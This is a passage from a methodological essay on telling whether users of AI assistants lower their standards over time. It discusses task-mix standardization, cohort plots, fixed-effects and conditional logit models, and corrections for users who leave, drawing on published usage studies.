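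The choice of days can also change the mix of tasks. In the June data, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Both weeks in the March comparison ran from a Thursday to a Thursday, so weekends are unlikely to explain the rise in personal use. Comparing a holiday week with a working week would be riskier. Deadlines can change the mix as well. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

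#### The gap between long-standing and newer users

The 5-point gap in success between people with at least six months' tenure and newer users also comes from the March report. The gap fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared the two groups only within the same O*NET task and cluster of similar requests, such as financial analysis and valuation of particular companies. It rose back to about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

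About 2 of the original 5 points therefore seem to come from the tasks that long-standing users bring to Claude. This is surprising, because those tasks were more demanding. Long-standing users were 7 points more likely to be using Claude for work, and their requests took more schooling to understand. AI research and startup fundraising were among the tasks with the longest-standing users, while newer users were more likely to want haikus or suggestions for party food. In the January data, Claude's success rate was lower on tasks that took more education, at 66% for college-level conversations against 70% for those below high-school level. Adjusting for tasks still narrowed the gap, so within this more demanding range long-standing users must have favoured tasks that Claude did well. An analyst who had adjusted by guessing which tasks were hard would have widened the gap.

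The gap's later rise from 3 points to 4 means that at least one of the factors added as controls had been making it look smaller, but Anthropic doesn't say which.

Because the sample covers a single week, none of the three figures measures change within a user. Suppose people who joined last summer have always succeeded 70% of the time, and people who joined last month succeed 65% of the time and always will. The sample would show a 5-point gap even though nobody had changed. It would show the same gap if the summer group had fallen from 72% to 70%. Controlling for the task makes the two groups more comparable this week, but it doesn't show how the summer group did in its first month.

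The Decoder goes further than Anthropic did and concludes from the gap that skill "improves with practice". Even if each user did improve, that would not show whether users had lowered their standards, because Claude's grades don't include the users' own judgments.

### Choosing the task labels

In the invented dataset, every task is plainly easy or hard. Tasks in real logs have to be labeled, and poorly chosen labels can leave most of a mix effect in place. Anthropic's January report gives the example of debugging, which may mean fixing a small error or reworking an entire codebase. Suppose users accept 90% of small fixes and 60% of large reworkings. If the two are equally common, users accept 75% of answers labeled debugging. If small fixes grow to 80% of debugging while debugging's share of the whole log stays the same, acceptance under the label rises to 84%. Both standardization and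 Kitagawa's method count this 9-point rise as a change in acceptance rates.

This kind of drift inside a label probably happens. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent running and deploying software grew from 14% to 21%. An analyst could easily hold those shares fixed, but the fixing jobs themselves also changed. Their estimated value, based on the price of similar work on a freelance marketplace, rose by about 32%, and the value of building jobs rose by 43%. Anthropic calls these estimates coarse, and an expensive job isn't always a difficult one. If the jobs did get harder, acceptance within each label would tend to fall, which could cancel the effect of lower standards.

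Better models may cause the drift. Anthropic warned in January that people might respond to a new model by bringing harder versions of similar tasks. Researchers can check whether tasks have become harder by running a few hundred requests with the same label from each period through a frozen model, one that does not change during the study. If the model fails more often on the later requests, the label has come to cover harder work.

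The obvious remedy is finer task labels, but these soon leave too few conversations in each cell. In a cell with 15 conversations and a true acceptance rate of 70%, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 12 points, compared with about 2 points in a cell with 500. The error is larger if a few people supply most of the conversations. Standardization can increase the error further because it takes each cell's weight from one month and its rate from another. If a task made up 20% of conversations in month 1 but has only 15 conversations in month 7's sample, that cell alone adds an error of around 2.4 points to the standardized rate. If the sample has none, there is no rate to put into the formula.

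Anthropic's published tables already leave out small cells to protect users' privacy. In the January report, most cells had to include at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts, and clusters of similar requests had to include at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. These minimums were never meant to guarantee precision.

How an analyst treats rare tasks can change a headline result. When Anthropic estimated AI's effect on productivity in the same report, it got 1.8 percentage points of growth a year from tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, and about 5 when it included every task that appeared at least 15 times. That calculation adds up gains across tasks, so rare tasks affect it more than they would affect an average, but they can change an average too. Analysts usually merge a label that has few conversations into the nearest broader one, or leave it out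 and report the share of conversations excluded. An analyst who makes that choice after seeing the acceptance rates can unintentionally bias the result.

A sensible check is to repeat the adjustment with broad, medium and fine task labels. If the remaining rise hardly changes between medium and fine, the labels are probably good enough. If it keeps shrinking, the labels probably still combine work of different difficulty.

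#### Labels that depend on the answer

Labels that depend on how the conversation went are the most damaging. If a labeller marks a task as hard whenever the user rejects the answer, and as easy otherwise, acceptance is 100% on tasks labelled easy and 0% on tasks labelled hard in every month. Kitagawa's method would then attribute all 19.3 points of the rise to the mix and none to the rates, however far standards had fallen.

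A model that labels task difficulty from the whole transcript can partly mistake a user's objections for difficulty. A long exchange full of objections looks like a hard task. If the same user later brings a similar task and accepts the first reply without complaint, the conversation is short and the task looks easy. Adjusting for difficulty would then remove the change the analyst wanted to find. Only the user's opening message avoids this problem, because anything they write later may be a response to an answer.

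In June Anthropic sorted conversations by their main output, such as an explanation, a report or an app. These categories suit a description of what people get from Claude, but it would be a mistake to use them to hold the task mix fixed, because a request for a website would change category once a newer model built the site instead of giving instructions.

The same caution applies to selecting conversations by how they went. Anthropic looked separately at Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, and noted that experts ran into trouble less often. Experts' troubled sessions were therefore likely to involve harder problems, and the average value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the least expert users to the most expert. Comparing how different people respond to trouble would therefore compare them on different tasks.

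Even the opening message depends partly on earlier answers. If Claude writes better code in March, fewer people need to come back in April to have it fixed, which may explain some of the fall in fixing sessions. Part of the apparent change in the mix would then be a benefit of the new model. An analyst studying the model's overall effect would want to keep that part, but one studying user standards should still remove it.

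Task labels, like grades, need to come from the same model every month. Anthropic changed its classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between its August and November 2025 samples. It describes the effects of such changes as modest, but even a modest effect could matter when the change to be detected is 2 points.

### When people stop asking for hard things

A user asks an assistant for contracts and financial models, gets poor ones, and by month 7 asks only for birthday messages. His acceptance rate rises. Standardizing for task mix removes the rise, and the analyst reports that nothing has changed. A critic could fairly object that the user has stopped expecting much from the assistant, and that the adjustment removed the evidence of this.

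A user's expectations are different from their standards. Expecting a poor contract is a belief about *q*, the quality of the answer, while the standard, *r*, is the quality the user would insist on. A user who stops asking for contracts may be as strict about them as ever. Someone willing to accept a mediocre contract would have less reason to stop asking, so a shift away from hard tasks can be a sign that standards haven't fallen.

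That reply doesn't cover users who start asking for less. A manager who used to ask for a full market analysis, and sent back the thin ones, may now ask for a one-page summary and accept it. She settles for less, although her threshold for each kind of task hasn't changed. This isn't standard lowering by the definition used here, but it is close enough that anyone worried about complacent users would want to know about it, and a standardized acceptance rate will not show it.

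We can't tell from the arithmetic which of these readings is correct. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a 2026 paper on ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, contrasts decomposition with mediation analysis, which assumes that one thing causes another through a third. Decomposition doesn't assume this, so the 10.05 points that Kitagawa's method assigns to the mix are only the part of the rise associated with a change in tasks. They could reflect a school holiday or widespread but unvoiced disappointment among users.

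The evidence from Claude suggests that disappointment shouldn't be the default explanation for a changed mix of tasks. The holidays, the advertising and the movement of coding to another product would all have changed the mix even if users were satisfied. When hard tasks disappear from a chat log, the user may also have moved them to a more capable tool and may be attempting more than before.

But people do sometimes give up. Anthropic found that, of the Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by apparent novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These figures cover single sessions, so they don't show whether the novices avoided similar tasks afterwards.

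An analyst could use records that follow users over time to tell whether people stopped bringing a hard task because they were discouraged or because their projects ended. Among people who brought the same kind of hard task in month 1, the analyst would compare those who mostly rejected the answers with those who mostly accepted them. If both groups drop the task at the same rate, their projects have probably ended. If those who mostly rejected the answers drop it much more often, discouragement becomes a better explanation, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Asking a sample of the users who stopped why they did so would help more than further modelling.

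Discouragement can also distort the part of the rise that is meant to exclude the effect of task choice. Suppose the hard tasks are split equally between two sorts, one with 60% acceptance and one with 20%, for an average of 40%. If users abandon the second sort, acceptance of hard tasks rises to 60% even though nobody's threshold has changed. January's report makes the same point about success rates, which overstate the model's ability if people avoid the tasks they expect to fail. When a hard category is both shrinking and gaining acceptance, it is worth checking which tasks have disappeared from it before attributing the gain to a change in users' standards.

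Since one number can't answer both questions, the analyst should report what users ask for separately from what they accept. In the invented dataset that would look like this:

| Measure | Month 1 | Month 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks per user per month | 5 | 8 |
| Hard tasks per user per month | 5 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate with the mix held at half easy | 67.5% | 77.2% |
| Accepted answers to hard tasks per user per month | 2.5 | 1.2 |

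Users accept a larger share of the answers to hard tasks than they did in month 1, but the last row shows that they accept about half as many, a drop that can't be seen in the acceptance rate. The first two rows are counts because shares alone could mislead. A user who kept all five hard tasks and added fifteen easy ones would also reach a mix of 80% easy tasks, without giving any up.

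## Separating new and heavy users from users who changed

Standardizing for task mix still gives heavy users more weight than light ones. Suppose half of an assistant's users always accept 80% of answers and the other half always accept 60%. Everyone starts with ten conversations a month, which gives an acceptance rate of 70%. Then the more accepting half start using the assistant three times as much. These heavy users now supply three-quarters of the conversations, and the rate becomes

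0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75%

No user has become easier to please. Averaging each user's acceptance rate across users gives 70% in both months.

Heavy users may often be more satisfied than other users. In the survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 114 people who used ChatGPT daily gave it an average satisfaction score of 3.89, compared with 3.28 from 25 people who used it less often. Daily use might improve people's opinion of ChatGPT, but people who already like it also have more reason to use it every day.

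Which average to use depends on the question. The average per conversation gives the share of all answers that people accept, which matters if the concern is how much unchecked code or advice is in circulation. The average per user is usually better for studying standards, because standards belong to people. But it is noisy, since someone with a single conversation has an acceptance rate of either 0% or 100% and counts as much as someone with a hundred. Setting a minimum number of conversations per user reduces this noise but leaves out the lightest users.

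A third option is to average each user's daily acceptance rates. A user who accepts her only answer on Monday and three of nine on Tuesday has a rate of 40% by conversation, but 67% if each day counts equally. The two rates will differ whenever problems lead to extra conversations, such as when people keep retrying a failed request.

Counting by request and counting by user can give different pictures of the same records. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a platform that runs AI models for developers. Counted by request, the typical input stayed about the same length over the year, while the median output fell from a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than one hundred. The paper also calculated each user's own median and grouped users by when they had joined. Newer users sent longer inputs than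 earlier ones, and there was no comparable fall in output. Part of the contrast may come from comparing joining dates instead of calendar months, and some of the heaviest users are probably automated programs. Even so, the per-request figures alone would not have shown that new users were behaving differently.

In the invented dataset, every user has ten conversations a month, so averaging by user doesn't change the 9.7-point rise. It also doesn't correct for changes in who the users are, which is the remaining problem in that dataset.

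### Cohort plots

A cohort plot shows whether an average is rising because people change after they join or because later arrivals differ from earlier ones. The analyst groups users by the month of their first conversation, calculates each cohort's acceptance rate in every later month at a fixed task mix, and draws one line per cohort. If the lines are flat but later cohorts sit higher, new users are raising the average, and individual users need not have changed. If every line rises, either people are changing after they join or the less accepting members of each cohort are leaving. The records have to cover many months because a single week gives only one point per cohort.

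The 800,000 original users in the invented dataset can be treated as one cohort. With tasks held at half easy and half hard, their rate rises from 67.5% to 76%. The 400,000 new users appear only in month 7, with a rate of 79%. Leaving them out reduces the overall rise from 9.7 to 8.5 points.

| Users counted | Month 1 | Month 7 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone present that month | 67.5% | 77.2% | 9.7 points |
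| Original users present that month | 67.5% | 76.0% | 8.5 points |
| Stayers only | 70.0% | 76.0% | 6.0 points |

The cohort's line is still too steep because the 200,000 strict users who later left are counted in month 1 but not in month 7. Including them lowers the month 1 figure by 2.5 points.

### User fixed effects

User fixed effects remove entrants and leavers together. The regression for the two months of the invented dataset is

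*y* = *α*ᵢ + *β* × late + *γ* × hard + error

Here *y* is 1 if user *i* accepted the answer in a conversation and 0 if not. The term *α*ᵢ is that user's baseline, which is low for a strict user and high for a lenient one. "Late" is 1 in month 7 and 0 in month 1, and "hard" is 1 for hard tasks and 0 for easy ones. The coefficient *γ* is the difference a hard task makes, and *β* is the change within users from month 1 to month 7. With more months, the analyst gives each month after the first its own coefficient.

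Subtracting each user's average from their own results makes it easier to see what the regression does. Fernández-Val and Weidner (2017) explain in *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* that, in a linear model, this gives exactly the same answer as estimating a baseline for each user. At the fixed task mix, a strict stayer goes from 60% to 66%. Her average is 63%, so she was 3 points below it in month 1 and 3 points above it in month 7. A lenient stayer goes from 75% to 81%, around an average of 78%, so the deviations are again −3 and +3. Both show a change of 6 points, and the subtraction has removed the 15-point difference between them. An entrant has results only for month 7, at 79%, so his average is also 79%, his deviation is zero, and he contributes nothing to *β*. The same is true of a leaver.

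Without the entrants, the estimate is therefore 6.0 points, 4 from the new model and 2 from lowered standards. Including them would dilute the effect of lowered standards to 1.2 points.

If the analyst runs the regression on individual conversations, heavy users regain their extra weight. A user with *n* conversations in month 1 and *m* in month 7 gets a weight of *n* × *m* ÷ (*n* + *m*), so someone with 100 in each month counts ten times as much as someone with ten in each. The analyst can avoid this by calculating one change per user and averaging those changes.

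The equation also assumes that a hard task lowers acceptance by the same amount for everyone, but in the invented dataset the drop is 40 points for strict users and 30 for lenient users. This doesn't distort *β* there because everyone's task mix changes by the same amount. If strict users had moved to easy tasks more than lenient users did, *β* would include part of the mix effect. Giving each user separate baselines for easy and hard tasks prevents that, but then the regression can use only the kinds of task that the user brought in both months.

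Conversations from the same person resemble one another, so treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. To avoid this, analysts usually resample whole users when they calculate the margin of error.

### Bing Copilot users in 2024

Hicke and Tomlinson provide the fullest comparison of changes within users and changes in a whole population. They drew two samples from Bing Copilot's English-language records between April and September 2024. The population sample contained about 1,000 conversations from each day, 175,061 in all. The user sample contained about 250 users who had been active on exactly one day, 250 active on two days, and so on up to 50 or more, for a total of 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. A simple random sample of users would have contained very few heavy users, since most people used Bing Copilot on only a few days.

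Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Users' sentences grew 6–10% longer, which they treat as a sign of more complex messages, and task completion rose by 0–2%. Some changes across the population were about three times as large as those within users, and some went in the opposite direction. For example, messages per conversation increased across the population, but moderately active users sent fewer per conversation over time.

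The largest change within users was that the number of different purposes and subjects they brought fell by about 10–30% between their first and last quarters. This narrowing could raise acceptance by itself, so a fixed-effects regression still has to adjust for tasks.

Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individual users. The completion rate of people active on at least 26 days was 19.3 percentage points higher for summarization tasks, and 4.6 points higher for text-generation tasks, than that of people active on ten days or fewer. Practice is unlikely to explain the gap, because heavy users already differed from light users in their earliest conversations.

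Hicke and Tomlinson checked whether later arrivals explained the population trends. They took people active on only one to four days and grouped them by when they had started. Those who started later resembled the later population. These people had little time to change, so the comparison is a good test of whether new users differed on arrival, but it doesn't show that heavy users who joined later differed in the same way. Bing Copilot may also have changed between April and September, and people who joined in September would have used the newer version from their first day.

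The threefold ratio may partly reflect the shorter time over which individual users were measured. The population changes span six months, but a light user's first and last quarters might be only days apart, and someone who joined in August had at most two months in which to change. Hicke and Tomlinson also note that their records stop at an arbitrary date, so any later changes are missing.

The completion label is weak evidence in either direction. Hicke and Tomlinson checked it on 300 WildChat conversations, where the model's label matched one annotator's 52% of the time and the other's 39%. The check deliberately included many conversations that the model had marked incomplete, and they estimate that agreement would be 72% and 81% on a typical mix. Most disagreements between the annotators concerned conversations with no definite task, such as a user typing only "Hi". Purely random errors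 would shrink the changes within users and in the population by the same proportion, so the ratio between them would stay the same. But the label partly measures whether a user had a concrete task, so a rise in completion could mean that more users came with one.

#### Grouping users by how active they turned out to be

Hicke and Tomlinson group users by how many days they used Bing Copilot over the whole study. Whether someone is in the most active group therefore depends partly on whether they kept using Copilot, which may depend on how their first conversations went.

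Suppose 1,000 identical new users each have a 70% chance of accepting any answer. On the first day, 700 accept and 300 reject. Half of those who rejected their answer and 10% of those who accepted it never return. Of the 780 who remain, 630, or 81%, accepted their first answer, compared with 32% of the 220 who left. Anyone who grouped these users by later activity would wrongly conclude that the future heavy users had been more accepting from the start. Their acceptance would then appear to fall from 81% to 70% on later answers, though none of them had changed.

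Task completion on Bing Copilot could follow this pattern, since a failed first task might discourage someone from returning. Part of the early gap between light and heavy users would then be due to luck, and a real improvement among the heavy users would look smaller than it was. Sentence length is less prone to this problem because it doesn't depend on how good the answer is.

The grouping also keeps late joiners out of the most active group, since nobody who started after September 5 could reach 26 days by the end of the month. This probably made the heavy users look less distinctive, because later joiners tended to write more complex messages. The heavy users also wrote more complex messages, even though few of them had joined late.

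A safer design would group people by their activity in the first two weeks and compare only what happened afterwards. It would also leave out anyone who joined too late to be followed for as long as the rest.

### How quickly habits settle

Other records also suggest that people form habits quickly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 139,535 conversations from 7,955 WildChat users. They separated the task in each opening message from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you help me", and used a language model to measure how similar the wordings were. Within about five conversations, the average long-term user had settled on two to four kinds of wording. The same users kept bringing new kinds of task, about two for every three conversations.

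Zhu and colleagues checked whether wordings might look more alike simply because each user had more of them to compare. When they shuffled the order of each user's conversations, the convergence largely disappeared. Much of their analysis covers only people with at least ten conversations over at least 15 days, which again selects users by how long they stayed. Those people already used more varied wording than other users in their first five conversations. However, wording also converged when Zhu and colleagues included users with shorter histories, so the selection is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

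Zhu and colleagues' claim about what causes the habits is less secure. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. They argue that this isn't only because some people are more polite, since the effect remains in a regression with a baseline for each user. But the regression treats those baselines as random effects, which assumes they are unrelated to whether the user wrote "please" early on. That is hard to believe, because polite people would be more likely to write "please" both early and later. Fixed effects don't need this assumption, but they couldn't test the claim either, because a user's early behaviour never changes and would be absorbed into the baseline.

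The same regression estimates that usage drifts very little with experience. The odds of writing "please" rise by about 6% over a hundred conversations. WildChat has no ratings, so these results don't show whether users' standards were equally stable. They do suggest that a user's first few conversations are unusual and make a poor baseline. An analyst can start the baseline at the sixth conversation and check whether the result changes.

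### Donated histories in which users did change

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found much larger changes within users. They sorted donated ChatGPT conversations by whether the user was asking for information, requesting a task, or expressing feelings or reflections. The expressive share grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth in all four countries they studied. To check whether new users explained this growth, they compared the first three active months of 449 people with their last three, a median of 20 months later. The expressive share rose by 13.7 percentage points within users (95% interval 12.0 to 15.3), and it rose for 81% of them.

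Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's cohort comparison supports the same conclusion. People who began in 2022–23 and people who began in 2024 showed nearly the same trend over calendar time, with an average gap of only 2.7 points. If later arrivals had been driving the growth, the earlier group's line would have stayed much flatter. Newcomers therefore accounted for little of the change here, though they accounted for most of it on Bing Copilot. The two studies cover different products and behaviours, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella followed people for much longer, so neither gives a general rule for how much of a trend to attribute to new users.

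The size of the increase is uncertain because a human reader agreed with only 35% of the classifier's expressive labels. Many of the rest were ordinary requests that included personal detail, such as a list of symptoms followed by a question about a medicine. The increase may therefore partly reflect people adding more about themselves to the questions they already asked.

Donated histories leave out people who had already quit, and this comparison also included only people with at least 30 conversations over at least 12 months. If people who began confiding in ChatGPT were more likely to keep using it, the donors would show a larger rise in confiding than everyone who started using it when they did.

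### What fixed effects leave in and leave out

A user's fixed baseline removes only what stays the same about that user. A new model, better prompting, less checking and a change of job all vary over time, so their effects remain in *β*. Such effects account for four of the 6.0 points in the invented dataset. Adding a coefficient for each month can't remove them, because those coefficients measure the changes the analyst is trying to explain. The effect of practice is hard to separate for the same reason, since a user's tenure grows by one month every calendar month.

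Zhu and colleagues studied 246 people who used GPT-3.5 and later tried GPT-4. After the switch, their wording departed from their recent habits by about as much as a beginner's wording varies. A fixed-effects regression would show this as a change within users, though the new model may have caused it. The same uncertainty applies to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's findings on expressive use. Users may have learned that personal detail brings better answers, or a more conversational ChatGPT may have encouraged them to share it.

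Fixed effects also can't measure change in people who appear only once. After Hicke and Tomlinson cleaned WildChat, it had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 network addresses, an average of about 1.4 each, so most addresses can't show a change over time. The Bing Copilot comparison of first and last quarters had to leave out people active on fewer than four days. A finding about stayers may still be the right one for a study of standards, but it shouldn't be described as a finding about all users. It can be wrong even for stayers if people tend to leave after an unusually bad month.

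An average change of zero can also hide changes in opposite directions. If half the stayers become 10 points more accepting and half become 10 points less so, *β* is zero. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that their averages could conceal this. An analyst can measure each user's change separately, but chance alone makes those measurements vary widely. Someone who accepts 70% of answers and has ten conversations in each month will typically show a difference of about 20 points, up or down, without having changed. Real changes of 10 points each way would raise the typical difference only to about 23. With thousands of users, an analyst can detect that the spread is wider than chance predicts, but can't tell which individuals changed.

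Comparing groups is more practical, as long as the analyst forms them from facts known in month 1, such as occupation or main kind of task. Acceptance in month 1 is a bad choice because users who happened to reject a lot that month will tend to accept more later, and those who happened to accept a lot will tend to accept less, even if nobody's standards change.

### Too few conversations per user

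The regression above models the probability of acceptance as a straight line. Many analysts prefer a logit model for yes-or-no outcomes because it works with the odds of acceptance and can't predict a rate above 100%. But an ordinary logit with a baseline for every user exaggerates changes when each user has few conversations. Greene (2004) describes the standard result that estimates are substantially too far from zero when groups (here, each user's conversations) are small, and improve as the groups grow.

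Newey (2007), in lecture notes for an MIT course, gives the textbook case, where the estimate settles at twice its true value. This happens with two observations per person. Suppose 1,000 users each judge one answer in month 1 and one in month 7. Between the two months 300 switch from rejecting to accepting, 200 switch from accepting to rejecting, and 500 give the same verdict twice. Among the 500 who switched, the odds of having accepted in month 7 are 300 to 200, or 1.5. The logit places each switcher's baseline halfway between the two months, which leaves only half of *β* to account for those odds:

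*β* ÷ 2 = log 1.5, so *β* = 2 × log 1.5

That is an odds ratio of 2.25, when the true ratio is 1.5. Adding more users narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove the bias, because each new user adds another baseline to estimate from two answers. Fernández-Val and Weidner show that when the bias is as large as one standard error, a 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 83% of the time.

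They also give a rule of thumb that the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. A stayer in the invented dataset has 20 conversations and one baseline, so the ratio is about one in 20, compared with one in two in the example above. Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects*, reports that earlier studies found little bias with at least 20 observations per group. But Beck is writing about data with a fixed number of groups, such as countries. He says his conclusions don't apply to surveys that interview many people a few times each, which most usage logs resemble more closely.

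Conditional logit, which the economist Gary Chamberlain proposed in 1980, avoids estimating the baselines. It takes the number of answers each user accepted as given and uses only which answers those were. In the example, it uses the 500 people who accepted exactly one answer. Of these, 300 accepted the later answer and 200 the earlier one, which gives the correct odds ratio of 1.5. Beck found conditional logit more accurate than ordinary logit even in groups large enough for the bias to be negligible.

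Both kinds of logit exclude users who accept everything or reject everything, while the linear model keeps them and counts their change as zero. In the example, the linear model estimates a rise of 10 points across all 1,000 users, while the rise among the 500 who switched is 20 points. Beck argues that both figures are correct but describe different people, and researchers often report them together without saying so. The 10-point figure is the relevant one for a change in the acceptance rate of all stayers.

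Some analysts need the user baselines as well as *β*, for instance to convert a logit result back into percentage points. Newey notes that the bias in such effects is less severe than in the coefficients. *Jackknife Inference for Fixed Effects Models* (2026) says the split-panel jackknife is now the default correction in many applications. The simplest version splits each user's conversations in half and estimates the effect three times, once from all the data and once from each half. Halving the data roughly doubles the bias, so twice the full estimate minus the average of the two half estimates cancels most of it. A comparison of month 1 with month 7 needs conversations from both months in each half. Splitting each history at its midpoint would put all the early conversations in one half and all the late ones in the other, so the change couldn't be estimated from either half.

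## Correcting for users who left

When users leave an assistant, the acceptance rate among those who remain can rise even if nobody has changed. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes cases of this from demography and other fields. For example, released convicts become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out of prison. Each of them may be growing more law-abiding, or the group may contain two kinds of people, one with a constant 6% risk of reoffending in each period and the other with a constant 1% risk. If 80% start out as the riskier kind, the group's risk falls from 5% to about 2.2% after 50 periods, because by then most of the riskier people have reoffended and are no longer counted.

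The arithmetic is the same for an assistant with strict and lenient users:

average acceptance = *π* × strict rate + (1 − *π*) × lenient rate

*π* is the share of strict users among those still present, and it can change while both rates stay the same. In the invented dataset, 200,000 strict users leave, which cuts *π* among the original users from a half to a third. This accounts for 2.5 points of the original users' 8.5-point rise, and the other 6.0 points come from the users who stayed.

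Departures can also hide a change in users' standards. Vaupel and Yashin imagine a species of fish in which the fat ones die sooner. Every fish may gain weight between the ages of three and four, yet the survivors' average weight stays about the same. Likewise, if an assistant loses its most easily pleased users, average acceptance could stay flat while everyone who remains becomes more accepting.

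### Leaving after a bad month

In the invented dataset, comparing the remaining users with their own past works because the users who left were strict, and strictness is a stable trait in that dataset. *Testing for Selectivity Bias in Panel Data Models* (Verbeek and Nijman, 1992) shows that fixed effects correct for leaving that depends on such a trait, since each person's baseline absorbs it. Leaving that depends on temporary changes in the outcome can still bias the result.

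Suppose 1,000 identical users never change their standards. Each month is equally likely to be good, in which case a user accepts 80% of answers, or bad, in which case they accept 40%. The true average is 60% in every month. After month 1, half of the 500 users who had a bad month leave. The month 1 average of the 750 who stay is

(500 × 80 + 250 × 40) ÷ 750 = 66.7%

By month 7 the stayers' good and bad months are evenly balanced again, and they accept 60%. A fixed-effects regression estimates a fall of 6.7 points, because their baselines include a month 1 that was luckier than usual. None of the stayers changed, so the estimate is wrong even for them. If their standards had dropped enough to raise acceptance by 6 points, the regression would have shown almost no change.

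### Weighting the users who stayed

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by letting some stayers stand in for similar people who left. Each stayer gets a weight of 1 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the probability that someone with the same record would stay. In the example, everyone with a good first month stayed, so their weight is 1. Only half of those with a bad first month stayed, so each of them counts twice:

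(500 × 80 + 2 × 250 × 40) ÷ 1,000 = 60%

The weighted average for month 7 is also 60%, and the false decline disappears.

Another common correction is to assume that leavers would have stayed at their last recorded value. In this example, that means filling in 40% for each of the 250 leavers, which makes the month 7 average 55%, a false fall of 5 points. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013) report in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* that research has found substantial bias from this method.

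Weighting fails when leaving depends on something the records don't contain. Suppose nobody leaves after month 1, but half of the people who would have a bad month 7 stop using the assistant in its first few days, before they have left any usable record. Month 1 data doesn't predict who will leave, so everyone who stays gets the same weight. Acceptance appears to rise from 60% to 66.7%, which looks just like lowered standards. A new manager who demands more careful work, which the log wouldn't record, could have a similar effect by making a user both stricter and more likely to abandon the assistant.

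Weighting can also introduce an error where fixed effects would have been enough. In the invented dataset, half of the strict users leave and all the lenient ones stay, so the right weights are 2 for strict stayers and 1 for lenient ones. Those weights give a rise from 67.5% to 73.5%, again 6.0 points. But real logs don't label users as strict. If the analyst calculates the weights from each user's acceptance over ten conversations in month 1, some lenient users who had an unlucky month will get large weights. Their acceptance returns to normal by month 7, which inflates the weighted rise to about 7.9 points.

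An analyst can avoid that error by calculating the weights only from months before month 1, the baseline. But if people leave because month 1 went badly, the weights need to include that month. The analyst therefore has to find out whether people more often leave because of a bad month 1 or for other reasons.

### Deciding who has left

Few people announce that they have stopped using an assistant, so analysts have to infer it from inactivity. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies Scout, an assistant that answers questions about patients' records at Duke University's hospitals. It counts users as retained in any month in which they ran at least one task, regardless of their activity in the months between, so someone absent in the third month could still count as retained in the sixth. By that measure,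 59.8% of users were active one month after their first, 47.5% after three months and 45.9% after six.

Scout's retention dropped only slightly between the third and sixth months. The remaining users may have settled in, but the curve may also have flattened partly because its later points cover different groups of people. The one-month figure covers 753 people and the six-month figure only 342, because recent joiners hadn't been around long enough to be counted. One-month retention also varied from 40.3% to 81.1% depending on when people started.

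An analyst can count users as having left once they have been silent for so long that few people return. The analyst can test a 60-day limit on older records by counting how many silent users return within the next six months. If 15% do, 60 days is probably too short. People who use the assistant once a month need a longer limit than people who use it daily. The records also have to continue past month 7 for at least the length of the chosen limit, or the analyst can't distinguish people who have left from people who are temporarily away.

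Heavy early use doesn't show that someone will stay. Yeh and colleagues defined power users as the 20% of users with the most tasks per active day, and 12.1% of them used Scout on only one day. Where possible, the analyst should also separate people who chose to leave from people whose employer cancelled the subscription, because a cancellation removes both satisfied and dissatisfied users.

### Looking at the months before people leave

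To see how acceptance changed before users left, the analyst can plot it by the number of months before each leaver's last active month, holding the task mix fixed, alongside stayers' acceptance in the same calendar months. If leavers' acceptance was always about 10 points below stayers', the leavers were probably stricter people, and fixed effects will correct for that difference. If it matched stayers' acceptance until a month or two before they left and then dropped sharply, bad experiences probably drove them away, and the analyst needs weights to correct for their departure. Real data may well show both patterns.

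Verbeek and Nijman propose tests that don't require a model of why people leave. One is to add the number of periods in which each person appears to a regression and check whether it helps predict the outcome. Others instead add an indicator for whether the person was present in every period, or in the previous one. The number of periods and the always-present indicator never vary within a person, so Verbeek and Nijman use random effects for these tests. They also compare estimates from everyone with estimates from only those with complete records. A large difference suggests that missing observations are distorting at least one of the estimates.

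Passing these tests isn't very reassuring. Verbeek and Nijman tried them on simulated data with 500 people and three periods. When a stable trait drove the absences, the number-of-periods test detected them almost every time, although the fixed-effects estimate was unbiased. When temporary shocks drove the absences, the fixed-effects estimate from people with complete records fell 78% short of the true effect, but the same test detected a problem no more often than chance. Comparing the two fixed-effects estimates did somewhat better, detecting the problem about one time in five.

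Usage logs cover many more people than that, which makes the comparison more sensitive. But it needs at least three months of data, because with only two, users who leave contribute nothing to either fixed-effects estimate and the estimates are identical. The comparison also can't detect an error that is the same size in both estimates. A more direct check is whether users are more likely to leave after a month in which they accepted fewer answers than usual.

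### Fitting and checking the weights

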